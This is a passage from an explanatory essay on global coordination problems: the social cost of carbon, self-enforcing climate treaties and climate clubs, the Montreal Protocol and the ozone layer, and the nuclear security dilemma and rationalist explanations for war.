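The figures are in dollars from slightly different years, but inflation explains little of the difference between them. In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless a law plainly required it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

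Academic estimates vary even more. Tol (2024), in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*, collects 14,884 of them from 528 papers. The estimates average $411 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the unit used for the other figures here. The most common estimates are far lower, at $14 to $20, and a minority of very high ones pull up the average. Newly added papers average about $171. Moore and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts, who thought the published estimates were too low on the whole. Reweighting the literature to match the experts' views gave an average of $284, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $32 to $874.

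Much of the disagreement is about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future costs. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so small differences in the rate matter a great deal. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and a little over $1 at 7 per cent. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) cites a model in which lowering the rate from 3 to 2 per cent raises the social cost of carbon from $80 to $185.

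The standard formula for the rate is

r = δ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of incomes, η is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is pure impatience, a preference for benefits that come sooner simply because they come sooner. If g is 1.5 per cent and η is 1, the rate is 1.5 per cent for someone who thinks all generations count equally and 3 per cent for someone with a δ of 1.5. No measurement can settle which of them is right, because δ is partly an ethical choice about people who are not yet born.

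Economists also disagree about whether warming makes the economy smaller or makes it grow more slowly. An economy that loses 2 per cent of its output once is still 2 per cent poorer a century later. If its growth instead slows from 2 per cent a year to 1.8, it is 18 per cent poorer by then. In one comparison that Bilal and Stock describe, the social cost of carbon was $33 with a single loss of output and $220 with slower growth. They think the evidence favours a lasting loss of output, of about 2 to 3 per cent for each degree of warming, without a lasting loss of growth. They add that a few decades of data cannot identify effects over a century. Only 579 of the 14,152 estimates in *Meta-emulation* (2025) assume that warming slows growth directly.

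A newer dispute is about which temperature to study. Most studies compare a country's output in its hot and cool years. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) instead uses natural swings in global average temperature, which track storms, droughts and heatwaves much more closely than local temperatures do. It finds that 1°C of warming cuts world GDP by more than 20 per cent in the long run, about ten times the usual estimate, which puts the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. This result is hard to check because there is only one global temperature record, and many other things affected the world economy over the same decades.

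Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that no study of this kind can be reliable. They reran several prominent ones and found that the results depended heavily on modelling choices and on a few economic disasters and miracles. In December 2025, a widely used study of climate damage in *Nature* was retracted. Central banks had built it into their scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Curtin and Burgess conclude that nobody should rely on a single figure, not that emissions are harmless.

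Several of the remaining choices raise the estimate. Counting a dollar lost by a poor person as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one roughly doubles it. Deaths from heat, which many models leave out, add between $36 and $221. So $200 is a reasonable round number, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Even a third of it would be well above what a country with a tenth of the damage would pay on its own.

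### Why climate treaties struggle

Nobody can tax governments, so a climate treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means each member must do better by staying in than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett showed in 1994 how hard this condition is to meet.

In the earlier example of ten equal countries, the first tonne each country cuts costs almost nothing, and the cost of the next tonne rises by $1 with every million tonnes cut. A country acting alone cuts 20 million tonnes a year and stops when the next tonne costs $20. If all ten sign a treaty that bases cuts on the damage to every member, each cuts 200 million tonnes a year and is $16.2 billion a year better off than with no treaty.

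Now one country leaves and goes back to cutting 20 million tonnes. The other nine no longer count the damage to the country that left, so each of them cuts 180 million tonnes instead of 200. The same calculation works for a treaty of any size:

| Members before one leaves | What the leaver saves | What the leaver loses from extra emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $19.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 4 | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
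| 3 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Members gain by leaving the treaty until only three remain, however many countries there are in the world. With three countries in the treaty and the other seven acting alone, emissions fall by 320 million tonnes out of a possible 2,000 million. Larger treaties can hold together under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but Barrett found that this happens mostly when they achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

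The treaty fails because its only punishment is too mild. The remaining members could threaten to abandon all their cuts, as in the "grim" strategy, but they would lose most of their own gains, so a country thinking of leaving might reasonably expect them to relent.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets, but only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Nearly every country joined, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in January 2026 and faced no penalty under the treaty.

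### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger punishment in 2015. Members of a climate club would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country example, a country gains a net $12.6 billion by leaving the treaty, so a tariff that costs it more than this would keep it in.

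A threat to impose such a tariff is also more credible than a threat to pollute. In the wheat example, a large country gains from imposing a tariff as long as nobody retaliates, so club members would want to carry out the punishment. Nordhaus assumed that nonmembers would not retaliate and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts was stable. A tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and about 5 per cent was enough at $50. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not hold a large club together, because the cuts cost more than the lost trade. This is a serious limit if the social cost of carbon really is $200 a tonne.

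The club also makes a country's decision to join depend on how many others it expects to join, as in the stag hunt, because a tariff from most of the world is a much greater threat than one from two or three small members. The hard part is getting the first large economies to start. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* considers a much harsher version, in which countries must accept carbon pricing as part of their existing trade agreements or see those agreements dissolve. The threat would be something like the full tariff war that Lashkaripour modelled.

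No such club exists, but the nearest thing to one is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making these goods, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Its main purpose is to stop leakage. It is a much smaller penalty than Nordhaus's tariff because it exempts most goods and charges only for the carbon emitted in making the rest.

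There is still little evidence on the effects of the EU's carbon border charge. Importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so emissions and trade have had little time to respond. The clearest effect so far is on policy. A government that charges its own steelmakers for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. The European charge was probably one of several reasons, since both countries had been planning carbon markets before the EU adopted it.

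The charge has also caused resentment. The COP30 climate summit in Brazil in 2025 launched a three-year dialogue on trade, according to C2ES (2026), an American climate policy group. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that many developing countries were still objecting to the charge at the next summit. They see it as a rich bloc taxing poorer countries for a problem that rich countries mostly caused. The tariffs of 2025–26 have also made a climate club harder to start. A country that already faces high American tariffs for unrelated reasons has less trade left to lose, and may not believe that joining a club would get them removed.

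### The record since Paris

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent in warming effect to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the *Emissions Gap Report* that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published in October 2026, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The total was very slightly lower than in 2024, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty, and emissions from fossil fuels rose. Total emissions have grown by about 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015.

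UNEP expects warming of about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C for current policies, but 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges. It projected that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C, which probably accounts for part of the increase in the estimate for the pledges.

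The size of the improvement since Paris depends on the starting point. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the 2026 climate summit, says that "some projections" before the agreement showed more than 4°C of warming, and compares this with 2.6°C now. This overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure is based on the policies of the time, while the current one includes promises that countries have not yet kept. On current policies, the improvement is a little over 1°C from a starting point of 4°C. Other projections from 2015 were closer to 3.5°C, which would reduce the improvement to about 0.7°C.

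The pledges also fall well short of the Paris goals. UNEP now regards a breach of the 1.5°C limit as unavoidable, and its most ambitious path has warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. These are the cuts from 2025 levels that each path would need:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if countries carry them out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Keeping warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
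| Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The last path also requires removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The harm from delay builds gradually. Every five years at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UNEP's executive summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reprinted.

Governments met again in November 2026 at COP31, the annual UN climate summit, in Antalya, Turkey. The talks ran two days late, the longest overrun in their history, and ended without the "Antalya pact" the hosts had proposed. The EU, the UK and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

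Nearly 200 countries decide by consensus at these summits, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the main conflict as between the EU and Saudi Arabia over the future of coal, oil and gas. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, blame the EU. They report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact, despite its weakness on finance, until the EU insisted on a commitment to move away from fossil fuels.

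This stems from a dispute over who should pay, which the example of ten equal countries leaves out. The draft text said that past emissions by developed countries had already used up about four-fifths of the carbon dioxide the world could emit and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. A poor country can want a global agreement and still refuse one that divides the cost equally.

The collapse will probably have little direct effect on emissions, because the draft urged and requested action from governments but contained no penalties. The summit still adopted some smaller decisions, and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. Willing countries can make such pledges without the consent of others, but they then lose whatever pressure a universal agreement puts on unwilling countries.

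### Cheap solar, wind and batteries

Most of the progress since Paris has come from countries doing what was profitable, and many more ways of cutting emissions are profitable now than in 2015. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, and the cost of battery storage fell by nearly as much. According to UNEP's summary, solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than was forecast ten years ago.

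Cheaper technology changes the incentives in the first table. A country that gains $20 from avoiding a tonne of emissions will not pay $80 to do it. If better technology brings the cost down to $10, the country will make the cut without a treaty. If solar power becomes cheaper than coal, the country would switch even if it cared nothing about the climate. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, use an American cost curve on which 23 per cent of the economy could give up fossil fuels by 2050 at no net cost, without counting any climate benefit.

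Bilal and Känzig also estimate how much further the United States and the EU should cut emissions for their own sake. On conventional estimates of damage, each tonne emitted costs Americans $22 and Europeans $28, which justifies decarbonising about 30 per cent of each economy. On Bilal and Känzig's own much higher estimates, each tonne costs Americans $226 and Europeans $216, which justifies decarbonising 86 per cent of the US economy and 84 per cent of the EU's, even if no other country acts. If that is right, the largest economies have little reason to free-ride, though smaller countries still would. But the result depends on the disputed damage estimates, and Bilal and Känzig urge caution because the margins of error are wide. They also had to assume that cuts cost the same in Europe as in America.

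Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of cheap technology from that of climate policy, because each helped to produce the other. Germany began paying generous prices for solar power in 2000, when it was very expensive. The demand encouraged manufacturers, mostly in China, to build larger factories and learn to make panels cheaply. German households paid for much of this through their electricity bills. Germany thus supplied a public good despite the incentive not to, and trade spread the cheaper panels around the world without any need for a treaty. Cheap clean energy probably accounts for most of the fall in projected warming, if we include the effect of the subsidies that made it cheap.

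It has not been enough to bring global emissions down. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Clean power has often met new energy demand instead of replacing coal and gas already in use. Cement, steel, aviation and farming are harder to clean up than electricity. On Bilal and Känzig's cost curve, the last cuts cost more than $240 a tonne, and the old dilemma still applies to them.

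### The dispute over extreme outcomes

The forecast of 2.8°C could be too high or too low. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of a very bad outcome should matter more than the most likely outcome. If there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, and each doubling of the loss is a fifth as likely, the possible losses add 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on to the expected loss, which comes to about 1.7. If each doubling is half as likely, every step adds 1 and the expected loss grows without limit. Statisticians call the second case a fat tail. Weitzman thought that climate damage had a fat tail, so a cost-benefit analysis built around the middle of the range could miss most of the expected damage.

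The world cannot lose more than everything it has, so Weitzman's version measured the loss in welfare, which in the model falls without limit as people approach having nothing. Nordhaus replied that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which, if applied consistently, would have society spend almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin from any cause. Weitzman accepted that one could cap the loss, but pointed out that the answer then depends mainly on the size of the cap.

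Extreme warming also looks less likely than it did in 2009. Weitzman used the studies available then to estimate a roughly 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, including the effect of slow feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, although its measure leaves out some of those feedbacks. The highest emissions scenarios have become less plausible too, now that clean energy is cheap.

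In the 2022 paper *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued instead that scientists had studied warming of 3°C or more far too little given how likely it was. They were less worried about heat alone than about how famine, extreme weather, disease and war might make each other worse. They estimated that with high emissions and high population growth, two billion people could be living by 2070 in places with an average temperature above 29°C. Such temperatures are found today almost only in the Sahara and on parts of the Gulf coast. The paper called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

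Matthew Burgess, a critic of the damage estimates, and two colleagues replied that researchers should not overstate catastrophic risks either, and that much of the literature already assumed implausibly high emissions. John Halstead, who reviewed the subject at length in 2022, could not build a model that put the probability of warming directly causing human extinction above 1 in 100,000. The Earth was more than 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago, and mammals did well. Even extreme warming would leave large areas cool enough to live and farm in.

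These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Halstead's figure is for extinction caused directly by warming, while Kemp's paper is mainly about the collapse of societies that were already fragile. The ancient climate shows that a hot planet can support life, but not that eight billion people with borders and fixed cities could adapt to one within a century or two. Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, reviews the evidence on output, health, conflict, food, disasters and migration, and concludes that unchecked warming would probably do substantial and unequal harm and could be destabilising. On present evidence, extinction from warming alone is very unlikely. A worldwide collapse also seems unlikely at 2.8°C, but no one has a good way to estimate its probability, so Kemp's request for more research is reasonable.

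Much of the damage would still last. UNEP warns that each fraction of a degree above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral reefs. A melted ice sheet takes many thousands of years to grow back, so its loss is far harder to reverse than a tariff, which a government can repeal in a day.

### Other environmental damage

Climate change is one of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that a group of Earth scientists proposed in 2009 as marking the conditions in which civilisation developed. The others include the loss of species, the clearing of land, fertiliser run-off and the thinning of the ozone layer. By the group's 2025 count, humanity had crossed seven of the nine, though the ozone layer was within its limit and improving. Critics object that several of the limits do not correspond to any known threshold, and that damage such as fertiliser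 run-off is mostly regional. The loss of species is probably the most serious of these problems after warming, because extinction is permanent and a UN-backed assessment in 2019 found that about a million species were at risk. It has a similar cause to carbon emissions, since a landowner who clears a forest keeps the timber and the farmland while the whole world loses the species. But a country that protects its own forests keeps many of the benefits, such as clean water. Economists find the loss of species very hard to price, and Bilal and Stock note that estimates of the social cost of carbon often leave it out.

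## The Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

The ozone layer is the clearest case of governments stopping a worldwide environmental problem before it did most of its damage. Ozone, a form of oxygen, lies mostly in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy it. In 2009 NASA scientists led by Paul Newman simulated a world in which production of these chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

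### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so from the 1930s manufacturers used them in fridges, and later in spray cans and insulating foam. They are also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

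Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and passes it to a free oxygen atom, leaving only ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a more stable compound. Bromine, which comes partly from chemicals in fire extinguishers, destroys even more ozone per atom.

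The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, explains that a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart. When the sun returns in spring, chlorine destroys much of the ozone overhead within weeks, leaving the "ozone hole".

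### What governments knew in 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would threaten the ozone layer. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but concern then faded. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that constant emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. The models behind these estimates left out reactions on cloud particles, so none predicted the ozone hole.

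In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. Scientists had not established the cause when diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987. Some blamed chlorine and others blamed winds or the sun, so the negotiators agreed to leave the Antarctic loss out of their calculations. During those same weeks, research aircraft flying from Chile found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was high. NASA announced the result two weeks after the signing.

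Governments signed the Montreal Protocol because of a theory, before anyone had proved that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. The Antarctic ozone hole had probably helped by alarming voters, but it mattered more after the signing. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, said it would stop producing them.

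### Why the United States would have acted alone

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1988 that meeting the treaty's limits would cost the country $21 billion. It valued the benefits at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone, mostly from preventing millions of deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born before 2075. Forecasts that long are shaky, but even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the benefits of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost. The United States did better by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

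Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses this to explain why the United States led on ozone but rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Britain held back on ozone but supported limits on greenhouse gases. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, summarise the explanation as a difference in what each country expected to gain and lose at home. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes Sunstein's claim that the lesson of Montreal is to use cost-benefit analysis. The EPA finished its study after the signing, which gives this objection some support and makes the study better evidence of what the United States stood to gain than of why it signed. But earlier estimates had circulated in Washington in 1987 and helped the treaty's supporters win an argument inside the Reagan administration.

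The cost was low partly because the industry was concentrated. About two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few factories to monitor and few firms to persuade. Substitutes were also feasible. DuPont had stopped looking for them around 1980 because CFCs were so cheap, but in 1986 it said it could produce some in about five years if regulation created a market. The big CFC makers were well placed to sell the substitutes, which would be more profitable than an old product that anyone could make.

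### How the trade ban made countries want to join

Many other countries had less reason to act. Poorer ones wanted cheap fridges, and skin cancer would affect people with pale skin most.

Suppose there are ten equal countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 50 and is worth 30 to every country, including the one that does it. If all ten do it, each gains a net 250. But whatever the others do, a country saves 20 by not phasing out its own CFCs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that treaty members refuse to trade CFCs, or goods containing them, with non-members, and that each broken trading link costs each side 10.

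| Other countries already in the treaty | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 50 |
| 9 | 90 | 20 |

Once six countries have joined, each of the others is better off joining too. The trade ban has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and when every country has joined, no country loses trade because of the ban.

Scott Barrett's account of why the treaty held centres on its restrictions on trade with non-members. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes it, the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join too. The threat of restrictions was credible because members had their own reason to impose them. Without them, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

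The ban alone could not have persuaded the first six countries to join. The treaty also relied on countries like the United States, which gained from acting anyway, and on a rule that it would take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. This rule meant that no country had to start cutting under the treaty with only a few others.

China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes in poorer countries. Poorer countries also had ten more years to make the cuts. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. In the example above, a payment of 20 would remove the incentive to stay out even without a trade ban.

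The ban and the money from the fund arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved. South Korea is better evidence because it did not draw on the fund. It had begun to expand its CFC production, then joined the protocol in 1992, apparently because it risked losing Western markets for its exports.

The 1987 treaty required members only to halve CFCs by the end of the century, which made it easier to sign while the science and the costs were uncertain. Members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them without each parliament ratifying it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements and finds that those with trade restrictions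 tend to have more amendments, though this may be because governments put trade restrictions in the treaties they already take most seriously.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that administers the treaty. The worst known breach involved CFC-11, which foam makers had used to blow bubbles into insulation. Countries reported almost no production after 2010. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, so somebody was probably making it in secret.

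Two investigations pointed to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper. Matthew Rigby and colleagues then examined spikes in CFC-11 measured at stations in South Korea and Japan, using weather models to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 they traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

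The cheating took about six years to detect, long enough to make it worthwhile for a firm. Nobody imposed trade sanctions on China. Exposure was probably enough because the cheats were companies breaking Chinese law, but it might not have been enough against a government that was cheating deliberately. The source of the rest of the increase is still unknown, partly because large parts of the world have no monitoring station downwind of them.

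Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note that emissions of HCFC-141b, a replacement chemical, also rose between 2017 and 2021. At the treaty's annual meeting in November 2026, governments discussed a gap between the reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. They agreed to seek more data, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that countries that might host the stations worried about legal liability and control of their data. Existing monitoring is shrinking too, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

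### When the ozone layer will recover

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

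The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. NOAA attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached around the year 2000.

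The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions have not matched these assumptions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

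### The Kigali Amendment

Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to cut HFCs under the same treaty. Rich countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036, and most poorer ones by 80 per cent by 2045. A ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified the agreement begins in 2033. The Secretariat counted 25 such countries in July 2026.

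The amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). At the November meeting, the head of the Secretariat gave a figure of up to 1°C, but that includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment. Governments also agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought this was too little.

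### Which conditions were luck

Barrett and others treat the treaty as a model for climate agreements, most recently in a 2024 article listed on Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page. Others doubt that its approach would transfer so easily. In a response printed with Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw argued that the comparison with climate change played down large differences between the two problems. It helps to separate the negotiators' choices from the circumstances they happened to face.

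| Condition | Luck or design |
|---|---|
| A few companies made nearly all CFCs | Luck |
| The largest economy gained from acting alone | Luck |
| Affordable substitutes existed | Mostly luck, though firm limits gave companies a reason to develop them |
| The ozone hole gave a dramatic warning | Luck, but finding it took decades of routine measurement |
| Outsiders could detect cheating from the air | Both: CFCs have no significant natural source, and governments paid for the stations |
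| The treaty covered a short list of chemicals | Design |
| Members restricted trade with non-members | Design |
| Rich countries paid poorer ones' extra costs | Design |
| Members could tighten the limits by a vote | Design |

Other treaties can copy the design, but it worked partly because phasing out CFCs happened to be cheap. In the ten-country example, the trade ban costs the last country outside the treaty 90. If phasing out CFCs had cost each country 100 instead of 20, even that last country would have stayed out. The fund would also have needed five times as much money per country. A treaty on carbon emissions is harder to achieve because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels, which makes cutting emissions more expensive.

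Narrowing a treaty's scope can recreate some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. Barrett criticises the Kyoto Protocol for covering every sector and greenhouse gas at once, which made the whole agreement only as enforceable as its weakest part. The Kigali Amendment instead covered only one family of gases, which had few producers and available substitutes. It shows that Montreal's design can work for a second problem, but not yet that it can work without those advantages.

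Luck with the chemistry also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds based on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone so much more effectively that the world might have had a worldwide, year-round ozone hole by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

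## The nuclear arms race and the risk of great-power war

The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, then dismantled most of them as it ended and in the decades after. The last treaty limiting those that remained expired in February 2026. A war between great powers would leave every side worse off than a settlement would, so it is a coordination failure like the others. But violations of an arms agreement are easier to hide than CFC violations were, because a warhead in a bunker emits almost nothing outsiders can detect.

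### The security dilemma

Suppose two neighbouring countries each want only to be left alone. One buys tanks to guard its border. Those tanks could also be used to invade, so the other country buys tanks too, and both end up poorer and no safer. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for situations like this, where what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure.

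Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve both purposes. A fortress, for example, gives other states little reason for alarm because it cannot be moved to attack them.

A nuclear power can see its rival's missile defences as a threat. It deters attack by being able to strike back after it has been hit, but a rival with good defences could strike first, destroy most of its missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that survive. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from countries such as North Korea. Russia has since built new weapons to get past American defences.

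### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Two states in an arms race can still settle a dispute without war, and both avoid the losses of fighting if they do. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is the standard account of why they sometimes fight anyway.

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each of them 20. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each country. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. More generally, if A would win with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share x satisfies

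p − a < x < p + b

Here, any share between 0.3 and 0.7 is an acceptable deal. The more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of acceptable deals, which is one reason to think nuclear weapons discourage war.

States can still fail to reach a deal in this range because they know things about their own forces that their rivals do not. If each country thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each expects 75 − 20 = 55 from war, and no split of 100 can give both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak state also gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong one may lose its advantage by revealing it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's weaknesses in the region, but revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work. Russia refused to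 compromise, and Japan attacked.

A deal can also fail because one side will have a reason to break it later. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory that yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war now would give all of it to the winner. With even odds and a cost of 20 to each side, war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480 to each country. Sharing the income equally is worth 500, so both would rather share. But A is growing fast, and from next year it would win a war 90 per cent of the time. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 20 = 70 to B, so A could demand a bigger share and B would have to settle for about 70. Even if A gave B the whole 100 this year, B would end up with only 170, against 480 from fighting now. A would willingly promise to keep sharing equally, but because nobody could enforce that promise, B does better to fight now.

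In this example, even if A would never attack, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon finds some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. In *Great power conflict*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the researcher Stephen Clare sees the same problem at the core of relations between the United States and China.

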